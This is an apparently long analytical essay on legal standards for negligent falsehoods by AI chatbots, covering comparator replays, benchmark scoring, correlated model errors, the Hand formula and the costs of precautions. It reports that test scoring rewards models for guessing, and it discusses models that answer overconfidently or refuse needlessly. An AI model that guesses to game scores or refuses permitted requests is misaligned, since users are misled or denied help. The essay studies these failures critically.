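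Even a released system can be hard to define. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Fable 5 passed about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's general index to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and Artificial Analysis counted those answers in Fable 5's score. Vals AI, another tester, published one set of scores that included the older model's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. When judging falsehoods, evaluators should probably use the combined product, because that is what users could have consulted.

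Small developers can't train a leading model, but they can often pay to use one. Evaluators should therefore compare a small company's system with the models it could have bought access to. A two-person firm that sells a pharmacy chatbot has no good excuse for a dangerous answer if another model at a similar price would have avoided it. If the only better model would have cost more than the firm earns, Abbott's exemption for prohibitive expense should protect the firm from being compared with that model, though it could still be at fault for selling a pharmacy chatbot at all.

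The European Union gives small software makers narrower protection. A larger manufacturer that builds their software into its product can agree in advance not to recover its losses from them. An injured person can still claim against either company.

Open-weight models make better technology available to more developers. A company can't easily claim that it had no access to a system as good as GLM-5.2, because anyone may download that model and use it commercially. But the company may not be able to afford to run it, because GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, the numerical values that a model learns in training, and needs expensive hardware.

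Publishers of open-weight models can't update or recall the copies that others have downloaded, so it would be fairest to judge them by the technology available when they published the model. The directive similarly exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. It would be fairest to judge a company that uses a copy by the technology available when the copy made the false statement. If the company built the model into a paid product in 2026 and is still using it in 2029, it has had three years to replace it.

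## Comparing the statement with what other systems would have said

Once evaluators have decided which systems count as the state of the art, they need to find out how those systems would have handled the disputed question. Evans and colleagues outline two ways to do this. Evaluators can put other systems in the same situation and read their answers, or they can show the disputed statement to specially built systems and ask how accurate it is.

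### Replaying the situation

In the example for the first design, the sales assistant overstates how much ultraviolet light its hats block. Evaluators would ask other sales assistants about the same hats, in conditions as close to the original as possible. The claim would be negligent if almost all of the other assistants said something significantly more truthful. "I don't know" counts as more truthful, so they don't have to know how much the hats block.

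Evaluators have to decide what to include in the replay. If the false claim was in the shop's instructions, most comparison systems would repeat it when given the same instructions, which suggests that the assistant was no more careless than they were. Evaluators could then run the replay again without the instruction that contained the claim. If the comparison systems now answer "I don't know", the falsehood came from the shop, and the shop should be liable for it.

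Evans and colleagues point out that this design needs several other systems that do a similar job. The first chatbot to advise beekeepers on diseased hives would have nothing to be compared with, and neither would a chatbot in a niche where every company uses the same underlying system. The design can also fail when there are plenty of similar systems. If every shop trains its assistant to sell as much as possible, all the assistants may exaggerate, and each one's exaggeration would excuse the others.

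Evaluators could build their own comparator for such cases, but doing this for many domains would be expensive. They would also have to decide how much weight to give the comparator's main task relative to truthfulness. For example, a hat-selling system built only for truthfulness might list every defect and sell nothing, while one built to sell as hard as its rivals would exaggerate as they do.

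Comparing a system with others helps little when the statement is a promise about its own behaviour. If a chatbot promises to send a reminder and then doesn't, we can't tell from other chatbots' answers whether it should have known it wouldn't send one. Evans and colleagues would probably treat a broken promise as negligent unless something unexpected had made it much harder to keep.

### Benchmark systems that score accuracy

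In the second design, the people who run the ground truth process give each statement an accuracy score between 0 and 1. For a clear factual claim, the score is the probability that it is true. For a vague one, such as "It will happen around 2pm", the score is a looser measure of how close the statement is to the truth. Evaluators then train a group of AI systems to predict these scores. The group should use varied methods, including the best available for truthfulness. Evaluators should limit its computing resources so that it is a fair benchmark for other systems.

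A statement is negligent if both scores fall below a set threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.3, and a chatbot tells a tenant that her landlord must give 60 days' notice. The evaluators read the law and score the statement at 0.05. If the benchmark systems score it at 0.2, the statement is negligent, because it was very probably false and AI systems of the period could detect that. If the benchmark systems score it at 0.6, the statement is just as likely to be false but not negligent, because even systems trained to spot falsehoods rated it as probably true.

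Probabilities need an exception. Suppose a chatbot gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning an election, when the evaluators' estimate is 5% and the benchmark's is 75%. The chatbot's figure is far from both estimates, so it would get a low accuracy score from each and fail, even though it is closer to the evaluators' estimate than the benchmark's is. Evans and colleagues therefore don't count a probability as negligent if it lies between the two estimates. If the chatbot had said 90%, it would have been further from the evaluators' estimate than the benchmark was, and the exception wouldn't apply.

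One set of benchmark systems can serve many domains because it only has to judge statements, not perform each domain's tasks, such as selling hats or advising tenants. But scoring statements consistently is difficult. People often find it easier to say which of two statements is more accurate than to give either one a number, and a small difference in the benchmark's score can decide whether a statement is penalized. For example, a statement might be penalized at 0.29 but not at 0.31.

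Regulators could make this standard stricter by updating the benchmark systems or raising the threshold. At a threshold of 0.65, the statement that scored 0.05 and 0.6 would also be negligent. But the higher threshold would apply to the evaluators' score too, so a system could be at fault for a claim that the evaluators thought 60% likely to be true. Separate thresholds for the two scores would avoid this.

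The second design will probably catch more falsehoods than the first, because recognising a false statement tends to be easier than producing a true one. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* The best model answered 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for correctness when it had to write its own answer. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a model can often reject a false answer that it might have written. The second design also fits the definition of a negligent falsehood better, because that definition refers to what an AI system could recognise.

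### Matching the original conditions

Manrique and colleagues gave every model the same prompts, with no internet access and with the temperature set to 0. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words, and at 0 it nearly always picks the most likely one. These settings are fair for comparing models with each other, but they would be wrong for replaying a disputed exchange. If the disputed answer came from a chatbot that could search the web and chose its words partly at random, the systems it is compared with should be able to do the same.

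A replay should use the user's exact words, the earlier conversation, the deployer's instructions and the same kinds of tools. It should test the versions of the other systems that were available that day, using only information that existed then. It may also need to reproduce the information the chatbot had about the user. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* describes research on how answers vary by user by Adam Berinsky, Chara Podimata and Charles Stewart III, who say it is too early for firm conclusions.

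After this first replay, evaluators could reword the prompt to see whether the error persists. They would need to do this separately for each model, because *Rethinking Hallucinations* found on several tests of factual knowledge that the split between random errors and errors that persist when the prompt changes depended heavily on the model.

If every comparator fails, evaluators should first check whether they left out information the comparators needed. All 15 models got the same 5 of 305 multiple-choice questions on Colombian law wrong, and one of the five concerned a specific government resolution that the researchers had not supplied. Almost every model also failed a question that depended on a 2024 court ruling, which was probably missing from the models' training data, and another with an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". *Rethinking Hallucinations* mentions medical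 questions that depended on images the models never received. If the original chatbot had the resolution in its context and the comparators didn't, their failure does not excuse its mistake.

### How many times to ask

Each comparator has to answer more than once because its answers may vary. Even 20 correct answers in a row are weaker evidence than they seem. A system that errs 14% of the time still has about a 5% chance of getting through 20 runs without an error, so by the usual statistical convention evaluators can't rule out a rate that high. After n runs without an error, the highest error rate they can't rule out is:

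1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The formula gives 45% for 5 runs, 14% for 20, 3% for 100 and 1% for 300. It assumes that the runs are independent, but 20 runs at temperature 0 may be little more than one answer repeated 20 times.

Small samples also make it hard to tell two systems apart. Suppose the disputed chatbot makes the mistake in 3 of 20 replays and a competitor never makes it in 20. If the two were equally reliable, all three errors would come from the disputed chatbot about 12% of the time. Evaluators would need more runs to conclude that the competitor was more reliable.

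Extra runs can't make up for having too few comparators. A thousand answers from one competitor reveal little about how the others behave. Evaluators should also define "almost all" before they see any answers, because otherwise they could choose the numbers that give the verdict they prefer. They might require, for example, that nine comparators out of ten avoid the falsehood in at least 95 of 100 runs.

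### Seven chatbots on how to vote

A large comparison of this kind took place before the US midterm elections of November 2026. Gardner (2026) describes the results in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, written for Innovating for the Public Good, the nonprofit that commissioned the comparison. Researchers put common election questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. They took the wording from Google's autocomplete suggestions to resemble what voters ask.

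In a sample from October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. A third of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

We can learn something about avoidability from these rates even without the individual answers. Suppose Claude and ChatGPT were asked the same 300 questions, and Claude got 100 wrong and ChatGPT 30. ChatGPT would have avoided at least 70 of Claude's 100 errors, because it made only 30 itself, though it might have avoided some of them by not answering.

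Part of the test used the developer interface that other companies use to build products on Claude. McQue reported that Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that some of Claude's safeguards may therefore have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the web interface.

The objection is reasonable in principle. In March 2024, the Las Vegas Sun published an account of an earlier election test that also used developer interfaces, and the test's organisers acknowledged that these don't always give the same answers as the web versions. But if the results were comparable, the choice of interface can't explain most of Claude's errors. It could still matter in a dispute over a single answer, because two interfaces can have similar overall error rates but get different questions wrong. Evaluators should replay a voter's question through the interface the voter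 used.

Microsoft told McQue's outlet, NPR, that it had improved Copilot's election answers, so putting the same questions to Copilot now might not show what it would have said in October.

Language can also affect the comparison. In three states, the researchers also asked some questions in Spanish. Gardner reports that 32% of the Spanish responses about voting were a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. If evaluators count every refusal as more truthful than a mistake, a chatbot that gives a wrong deadline may look more negligent in Spanish only because its competitors answered less often in Spanish. Evaluators could check for this by asking each comparator some similar questions with well-established answers. If it refuses those too, its refusal to answer the disputed question isn't a sign of care.

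### When different models make the same mistake

Both designs assume that other systems provide a separate check. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this using results from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. On the other, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

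Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. As models improve, they may therefore make fewer mistakes but share more of those that remain. In the more recent study of Colombian law, models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

Part of this agreement arises because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, correct for this. They had 38 models answer questions from ten benchmarks, five times each. For each pair of models, they took the cases where at least one was wrong and measured how often both gave the same wrong answer. They then estimated how often this would happen by chance, given how error-prone the two models were and how strongly each wrong answer attracted the other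 36. The corrected figure is:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

If two models shared a wrong answer in 30% of cases and would be expected to do so in 20% by chance, the corrected figure would be 0.1 ÷ 0.8 = 0.125. A figure of 0 would mean they shared errors no more often than expected by chance. The average was around 0.14, so models share errors beyond what tempting answers explain, but by much less than the raw percentages suggest.

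Forecasts from different models overlap even more. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports that on 568 forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model had an average correlation of 0.77, while those of human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) concludes that asking all three is only marginally more informative than asking one. A standard formula gives the number of independent forecasters that n correlated ones are worth, where r is the average correlation:

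n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

For the three models, this is 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2. For three people with a correlation of 0.2, it would be about 2.1.

Shared errors mostly make the test too lenient. If one comparator reliably gives the right answer, evaluators know that an AI system could have avoided the falsehood. But if all the comparators repeat the falsehood, they may have learned it from the same websites. Evaluators using the test would then excuse popular misconceptions, which users are likely to hear from every chatbot they try.

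The verdict can therefore depend on how many comparators must succeed. At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions about Colombian law, but a majority vote among them was right on only 84.3%. On about one question in seven, the vote was wrong even though some model had chosen the right answer. A model that gave the most common wrong answer to one of these questions would be at fault if only one comparator had to succeed, but excused if most had to. With four options and 15 models, though, a single right answer might be a lucky guess, so evaluators should check that the successful model can repeat it.

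The second design has the same weakness. Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others and found that it overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct whenever it would have given them itself. The effect was often stronger for models from the same company as the grader. A benchmark system that has learned a popular falsehood might score it at 0.6, and the statement would then not be counted as reasonably avoidable. If the evaluators also relied on such a system to establish the truth, they might not notice that the statement was false.

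When comparators all disagree with the evaluators, the evaluators may be wrong. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examines six problems on which a panel of four models agreed unanimously but their answer was marked wrong against the answer key. In two, the panel was right but had written its answer in a different format. In a third, the models gave an energy of 1,900 kilojoules per mole and the key gave 11.44 kilojoules per gram, which is the same quantity in different units. Whether the models' answer counts as a falsehood there depends on what the question required.

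Evaluators can reduce the overlap by choosing more varied systems to compare. In *HalluScore* (2026), two Qwen models had a 69.8% overlap in the questions on which they hallucinated, while GPT-5's overlap with most other models was often below 35%. But models from different companies can still make the same errors. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had said the models were related.

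Tieman and Markou propose a way to detect such similarities from ordinary text. They compress two models' answers together and measure how much space this saves over compressing them separately. Large savings mean the answers share many patterns. After adjusting for which characters each model uses, they found that the least similar pairs shared about half as many excess errors as the most similar ones. Comparing the meanings of the answers didn't reveal this difference. The relationship is modest, but the method doesn't require access to the models' inner workings.

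The type of error matters too. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) found that, in Rust code, 55% of the modules that models invented appeared in more than one model's code, compared with 25% of their other inventions. It says the invented modules probably reflect gaps in the training data, while the other errors depend more on context. Evaluators should therefore give less weight to other systems making the same error when it is of a kind that models tend to share.

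Evaluators could also run the replay again with one precaution added. Suppose ten chatbots all give an outdated registration deadline from memory, but nine give the right one after a web search. The error was common but easy to catch, just as most tugs missed a weather warning they could have heard with a radio. Evaluators could then fault the statement even though every competitor would have made the same mistake without searching.

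### One statement or an error rate

The replay test can instead be too harsh when models don't share errors. Suppose eleven chatbots each get 5% of questions wrong, and their errors are independent. When one makes a mistake, there is about a 91% chance that at least nine of the other ten get the question right. Nearly all of each chatbot's errors would therefore count as negligent, even though all eleven are equally accurate. If all eleven made exactly the same errors, none of those errors would count as negligent.

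A developer might reasonably object that its product is as good as any other. Evaluators could reply that the developer should have checked the product's answers against a second model, which would have caught most of these errors. That is a good reply if the check is cheap enough, but the evaluators are then holding the developer to the standard of several systems working together, which no single competitor meets.

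An alternative is to judge the system's overall error rate, as Diamantis would. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, explains why this fits poorly with negligence law. He mainly discusses people, such as doctors, who use AI to help them make decisions. When a doctor makes a mistake unaided, a court can ask what the doctor should have done differently. When the mistake comes from an AI tool, it may be one of the "statistical certainties" built into the technology, which the doctor could not have predicted or prevented. AI might then reduce the total number of injuries but leave the remaining victims with nobody to hold responsible.

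How much this matters depends on what the law is for. Selbst notes that someone who cares only about preventing accidents can use whichever rule prevents the most. A regulator with that aim could reasonably rely on error rates. But on the view that negligence law exists to put right a wrong done to a particular person, neither a low nor a high error rate settles whether the voter who missed the deadline was wronged. Even an error-prone system might have repeated a wrong deadline from the election office itself.

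Evaluators can use both measures if they judge individual statements first and then count how many were negligent. Evans and colleagues suggest assessing a whole system partly by how often it states negligent falsehoods and how bad the worst ones are. Unlike a plain error rate, this count leaves out errors that no AI could have caught.

A replay also partly addresses Selbst's concern, because it provides evidence about the particular statement. Evaluators can put the voter's question to a hundred fresh copies of the chatbot and its competitors, whereas a court can't send a hundred doctors back to the same patient. If the competitors are right every time, the voter has a strong case that her chatbot should have been right too. If the chatbot is wrong in 3 runs out of 100 and its best competitor in 2, the evidence is still only statistical, and she would have to point to a specific precaution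 that would have caught the error.

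## Weighing the cost of avoiding the error

Once the voter has named a precaution that would have caught the error, evaluators have to decide whether her chatbot should have taken it. They can't require every precaution that prevents errors, because declining to answer always does, and a chatbot that never answered would be useless. Whether a falsehood was reasonably avoidable therefore depends on how much money and time it would have taken to avoid, and how many useful answers the chatbot would have withheld.

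### The Learned Hand formula

The best-known method of weighing these costs comes from Learned Hand, the judge in the case of the tugs without radios. He set it out in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944, the barge *Anna C* lay at a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour. Two men from a tug checked the mooring lines, but the lines failed soon afterwards and six barges drifted off. The *Anna C* hit a tanker, whose propeller made a hole near her bottom. Two tugs with pumps could have kept her afloat, but the attendant who should have been on board had left the previous afternoon and nobody knew she was leaking, so she sank.

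The court had to decide whether the barge's owner had also been careless, since this would reduce what it could recover. Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is negligent if:

B < P × L

Hand put no numbers into the formula. He reasoned that an accident was fairly likely in a crowded wartime harbour where crews were moving barges in a hurry, and that it was fair to expect the owner to keep someone aboard during working hours. He wrote that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison", and left open whether anyone had to stay aboard at night. The owner recovered only two-thirds of its loss from the sinking.

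For a chatbot, L is the harm a false answer does to the person it misleads and anyone else it affects. P and L vary with the question, as the danger to a barge varies with the weather and the traffic. A wrong registration deadline does more harm in the last week before the deadline than a year earlier, so the chatbot should put more effort into checking the date in that week.

### Counting one precaution at a time

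Suppose a check costs 2 cents per answer and cuts the error rate from 4% to 1%. If an error costs $5 on average, the check saves 3% × $5 = 15 cents per answer, so the developer should use it. If an error costs 50 cents, the check saves only 1.5 cents, which is less than it costs. The check breaks even when an error costs 2 ÷ 0.03, or about 67 cents.

The developer didn't know in advance which answer would be false, so it would have had to check about 33 answers, at 2 cents each, to prevent one error. For someone who lost $5 to that error, the fair comparison is therefore with about 67 cents, not the 2 cents for checking her answer alone. Prevention would still have cost less than her loss, but by a much smaller margin than she might think.

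Each further precaution is worth requiring only if it saves more than it costs. Suppose an error costs $5, and a second check costs another 2 cents per answer and cuts errors from 1% to 0.8%. The second check saves only 1 cent per answer, so it isn't worth requiring. But the two checks together cost 4 cents and save 16, so an evaluator who looked only at the total would wrongly require both. A developer could make the opposite mistake, perhaps deliberately, by bundling a cheap, effective check with an expensive one and arguing that the package costs too much.

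### What search, reasoning and review achieve

Web search is the obvious precaution for facts that change. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, put 144 difficult questions about such facts to 13 models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, set to reason at length, got 48.6% right without search and 70.1% with OpenAI's own search tool. Search roughly doubled the cost of running the model, from 4 to 8 cents a question, not counting the search provider's fees. Such fees ranged from about 0.5 to 1.4 cents per query in July 2026, according to prices collected in *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents with limited budgets.

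GPT-5.4 did worse with other search tools than with none, getting 41.0% right with Tavily and 36.1% with DuckDuckGo. Even with OpenAI's tool, in 88.9% of the GPT-5.4 failures that Hu and colleagues reviewed, the model would have gone wrong with the right pages among its results, mainly because other pages contradicted them. A user who argues that search would have prevented an error should therefore show that a tool the developer could have used would have prevented it.

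A deployer can sometimes do better by supplying the right document itself. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026) tests models on business questions that depend on particular documents. GPT-5.4 answered fewer than 1% correctly unaided, 11% with web search and 56% when given the right documents. An airline already has its own fare rules, so supplying them would take very little effort or money.

Models can also reason for longer before they answer. Thomas, Shum and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance*, using the rules for shipping dangerous goods, where a mistake can cause a fire or explosion at sea. They ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 without reasoning and at three levels of reasoning effort. They also gave three cheaper models web search and had them look up entries in the official list of dangerous goods.

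The table below shows some of the gains from both studies. The last column divides the added cost by the gain in accuracy. This ratio is approximate for the dangerous goods questions because their costs are averages over several kinds of question.

| Precaution | Right answers, before and after | Added cost per question | Cost per extra right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, GPT-5.4, changing facts | 48.6% → 70.1% | 4.2 cents, plus search fees | 20 cents, plus search fees |
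| Low reasoning instead of none, GPT-5.5, dangerous goods | 71.9% → 90.1% | 1 cent | 6 cents |
| High reasoning instead of low, GPT-5.5, dangerous goods | 90.1% → 90.7% | 6 cents | almost $10 |
| Search, GPT-5.4 Mini, dangerous goods list | 32.2% → 81.9% | 0.6 cents | 1 cent |
| Search, Claude Sonnet 4.6, dangerous goods list | 63.7% → 69.3% | 38 cents | almost $7 |

If an error costs $5, a developer using GPT-5.5 should clearly turn on low reasoning but needn't pay for high. The gain from high reasoning may not be real, since Thomas and colleagues asked each question only once and the medium setting scored slightly below the low one. High reasoning also took about 32 seconds per question, compared with 8 for low and 2 for none. But $10 and half a minute would be trivial if they really prevented an error about a cargo that could kill a ship's crew.

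The same precaution can be worth its cost for one model but not for another. Search made GPT-5.4 Mini about 45 times as expensive to run, but the model had cost only 14 cents per 1,000 questions without it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained much less from search at a far higher price, and on multiple-choice questions search lowered its score from 57.9% to 51.0%.

Using a different model is often the cheapest precaution. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.4% on the multiple-choice questions at its low setting, for $4 per 1,000 questions. GPT-5.5 scored lower at its high setting and cost almost $70 per 1,000. A developer who quotes the price of one expensive method hasn't shown that an error was too expensive to avoid. Evaluators should measure the cost of avoiding an error by the cheapest method that would have worked, including the cost of switching to it.

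A second model can check the first one's answers using about as much computation as generating another answer. It will miss some errors, especially those that both models make, and it will flag some true answers as false. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 answers are false, and the checker flags half of these and 5% of the true answers. It then flags 20 false answers and 48 true ones. If the chatbot withholds everything the checker flags, users lose more than two true answers for every false one they avoid.

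A human reviewer could identify the correct answers among those flagged. If reviewing an answer costs $2 and the reviewer is always right, reviewing the 68 flagged answers costs $136, or $6.80 for each error caught. Reviewing all 1,000 answers would cost $2,000 and catch all 40 errors, but catching the additional 20 would cost about $93 each. A hospital might pay that much to check drug doses, but a film recommendation service would not pay it to check its suggestions.

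Reviewers also make mistakes. Thomas and colleagues estimated that people taking courses on the dangerous goods rules would average 83.8% on the multiple-choice questions, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro's score. But the trainees were working from memory, and a reviewer who looked up the rules should do much better. Gemini's answers still need that kind of review, because even at its high setting it was right on only about half of the list's stowage codes, which set conditions on where in a ship a substance may go.

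### Why models get rare facts wrong

Some errors are a predictable result of how models learn. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

They explain such errors by comparing two tasks, producing true statements and judging whether a given statement is true. Anyone can turn a language model into a judge by counting a statement as true whenever the model gives it a high enough probability. A model that produced only true statements, with probabilities that matched its training data, would therefore also be a good judge. If good judgment is impossible on some subject, such a model must make errors there. When half the statements to be judged are true and half false, the result is roughly:

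rate of false statements ≥ 2 × rate of misjudged statements

No pattern connects a person to a date of birth, so a model cannot work out a birthday it has not seen. The mathematician Alan Turing found that you can estimate how much a sample has missed by counting the items that appear in it exactly once. For example, a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once should expect to see plenty of new ones. By the same reasoning, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

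With 100 million training examples and 364 possible wrong dates for each person, the exact bound is lower by about 2 percentage points, plus an allowance for any mismatch between the model's probabilities and its training data.

This result applies to base models, which have only learned to imitate text. Developers train them further before release and can teach them to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a list of stored answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it said "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's article about the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, also rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because models can decline to answer. A developer therefore has to explain a wrong birthday by saying why the chatbot neither looked up the date nor declined to answer, and can't excuse it because some wrong birthdays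 are statistically expected.

Errors with other causes need other precautions. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. Models process text in chunks rather than letters, which makes counting letters hard. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spelled the word out and found the one D. More reasoning was the right precaution here, but it could not have supplied a missing fact such as Kalai's birthday.

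### When a guess is worth the risk

Developers have had a reason to teach their models to guess. Most tests of AI give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, so a model gets the highest expected score by always guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and the tenth gave only a little.

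A later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature* in 2026, shows how misleading this scoring can be. On 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was right 20.6% of the time and the newer GPT-5-mini 16.0%, so o4-mini is better by the usual scoring. But o4-mini was wrong on 76.8% of the questions, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5-mini, which declined to answer most of them. Any developer can score its own models differently, so the fact that others also train for high test scores is a weak excuse, as common practice was for the tugs without radios.

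Kalai and colleagues suggest that tests should state a confidence threshold, t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is above zero only if p, the probability that the answer is right, is greater than t. If a wrong answer loses three times as many points as a right one gains, then t/(1 − t) = 3 and t = 0.75, so the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. If a wrong answer loses nine times as many, the threshold is 90%.

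Hand's formula gives the same threshold when applied to abstention. The burden of abstaining is the chance that the answer would have been right, multiplied by the value of a right answer. The expected harm of answering is the chance that the answer would be wrong, multiplied by the harm a wrong answer would do. In the example, the two are equal at 75% confidence, since 0.75 × 1 = 0.25 × 3.

The right threshold depends on the question. The *Nature* paper contrasts a made-up meaning for an acronym, which does little harm, with a wrong weight limit for a lift. Kalai and colleagues think it impractical to work out the ideal penalty for every use, so they want each test to state one openly, even if it is somewhat arbitrary. Evaluators judging a single statement have an easier task, because they don't need an exact threshold to see that 30% confidence is too low for stating a lift's capacity.

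Telling a model the threshold doesn't guarantee that it will answer accordingly, and models judge their own accuracy unevenly. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, four leading models of late 2025 received the scoring rules with each question. They declined to answer more often as the penalty for a wrong answer rose, but not often enough. When the penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero and would have done better by never answering.

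As a simple precaution, the model answered each question twice, judged whether its answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. Without any mention of penalties, this cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% of the questions to 14%, while its right answers fell from 49% to 42%. Per 100 questions, it gave up 7 right answers to avoid 30 wrong ones, which is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least a quarter as much harm as a right one does good. Gemini 3 Pro gave up 10 right answers to avoid 19 wrong ones, so a wrong answer would have to do about half as much harm as a right one does good.

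The developer also has to pay for a second answer and the comparison. Most of the benefit came from abstaining. When the models had to answer every question and could only pick the better of their two attempts, their accuracy rose by only 1 or 2 percentage points.

Training can make a model more willing to abstain without requiring repeated attempts at each question. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility: Learning When Not to Answer in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for saying "I don't know" reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. It also reports that developers could adjust this trade-off by changing the size of the reward.

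When the researchers told GPT-5-mini to answer every question, its right answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, but its wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. Its usual caution therefore prevented about 56 wrong answers per 100 questions, while users missed out on about 6 right ones. On questions this hard, almost any user is better off with the caution.

### The cost of too much caution

On easier questions, an overcautious system can do more harm than good. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) describes a 50-question test in which an instruction to abstain stopped GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from giving any unsupported answers. But both models also declined 10% of the questions they should have answered. The test was small and the models date from 2024, so the figure is weak evidence about current systems, but the problem isn't limited to these models.

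The harm of an unnecessary refusal depends on what the user does next. If a pharmacy chatbot refuses to answer a question about a drug interaction, the user can call the pharmacist at noon, but at three in the morning she might guess, skip a dose she needs or ask a less reliable chatbot. An evaluator who treats refusals as harmless would count the chatbot as careful in both cases.

A rule that penalises only falsehoods will tend to make developers too cautious unless evaluators also count needless refusals, because people can complain about false answers but often never learn what useful answers they missed. A hedged answer is often the best compromise. "Probably the 14th, but check with the election office" gives the voter most of the benefit of a correct answer and does less harm if the date is wrong.

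### Development costs, scale and small budgets

Some precautions cost the same for every answer, while others require a large payment in advance. Suppose a developer can spend $2 million on training that would cut its chatbot's error rate from 4% to 3%. If the chatbot will give a billion answers before the next version replaces it, the training prevents 10 million errors at 20 cents each. If it will give only a million answers, the training prevents 10,000 errors at $200 each. If each error costs $5, the developer should pay for the training in the first case but needn't in the second.

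This doesn't justify a lower standard for small developers in general. A check that costs 2 cents per answer and saves 15 cents is as worthwhile for a company with a thousand users as for one with a billion. If small companies rent the model from a large one, evaluators should spread the $2 million over all the answers the model gives, across every company's products.

A developer's lack of money should count for even less. Hand's formula compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it prevents, and leaves out the wealth of the person who should have taken it. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, notes that the law would expect an unpaid hobbyist to know the same common techniques as a paid expert. A company that can't afford the 2-cent check could raise its price by 2 cents. If it can't find customers at that price, it should offer a narrower service or none, because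 otherwise its users bear losses to keep it in business.

Abbott's exemption for prohibitively expensive technology, such as the $1 million car, fits this view if "prohibitive" means out of proportion to the benefit. If the exemption also covered precautions that were worth their cost but that a particular company couldn't afford, it would reward companies for starting out with too little money.

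### Harms that are hard to price

One objection to these calculations is that some harms have no sensible price. If a chatbot falsely tells an employer that a job applicant was convicted of fraud, the applicant may lose not only a salary, which is easy to count, but also his reputation. False answers can also weaken trust in accurate sources, and each person's share of that loss is so small that nobody would think of claiming it. Even financial losses cause difficulty. Choi explains that courts often dismiss claims for purely economic loss, partly because the amounts are hard to establish and the number of claims could be unlimited.

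Economists reply that a developer still makes the choice when it refuses to name a price. If it declines to spend $100 to prevent one false accusation, it has treated the accusation as costing less than $100. Courts also put figures on pain and lost reputation when they award damages for them.

Evaluators can often compare the harm of an error with the cost of preventing it, without putting an exact figure on the harm. If low reasoning prevents a false accusation of fraud for 6 cents, they only need to decide whether the accusation does more than 6 cents' worth of harm. The exact value matters only when the precaution is expensive enough to make the decision close. This method works well for harm to an identifiable person, but less well for harm to public trust, because each error does a tiny amount of damage that evaluators will be tempted to round down to zero. A regulator could instead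 set a higher confidence threshold for subjects such as elections, so that evaluators don't have to estimate the damage each time.

### Who pays for errors that weren't worth preventing

Hand's formula also leaves some victims without a remedy. If preventing an error would have cost more than the expected harm, the developer was not negligent and the victim bears the loss. It seems unfair that she loses her money because it was cheaper overall to let the system mislead some people.

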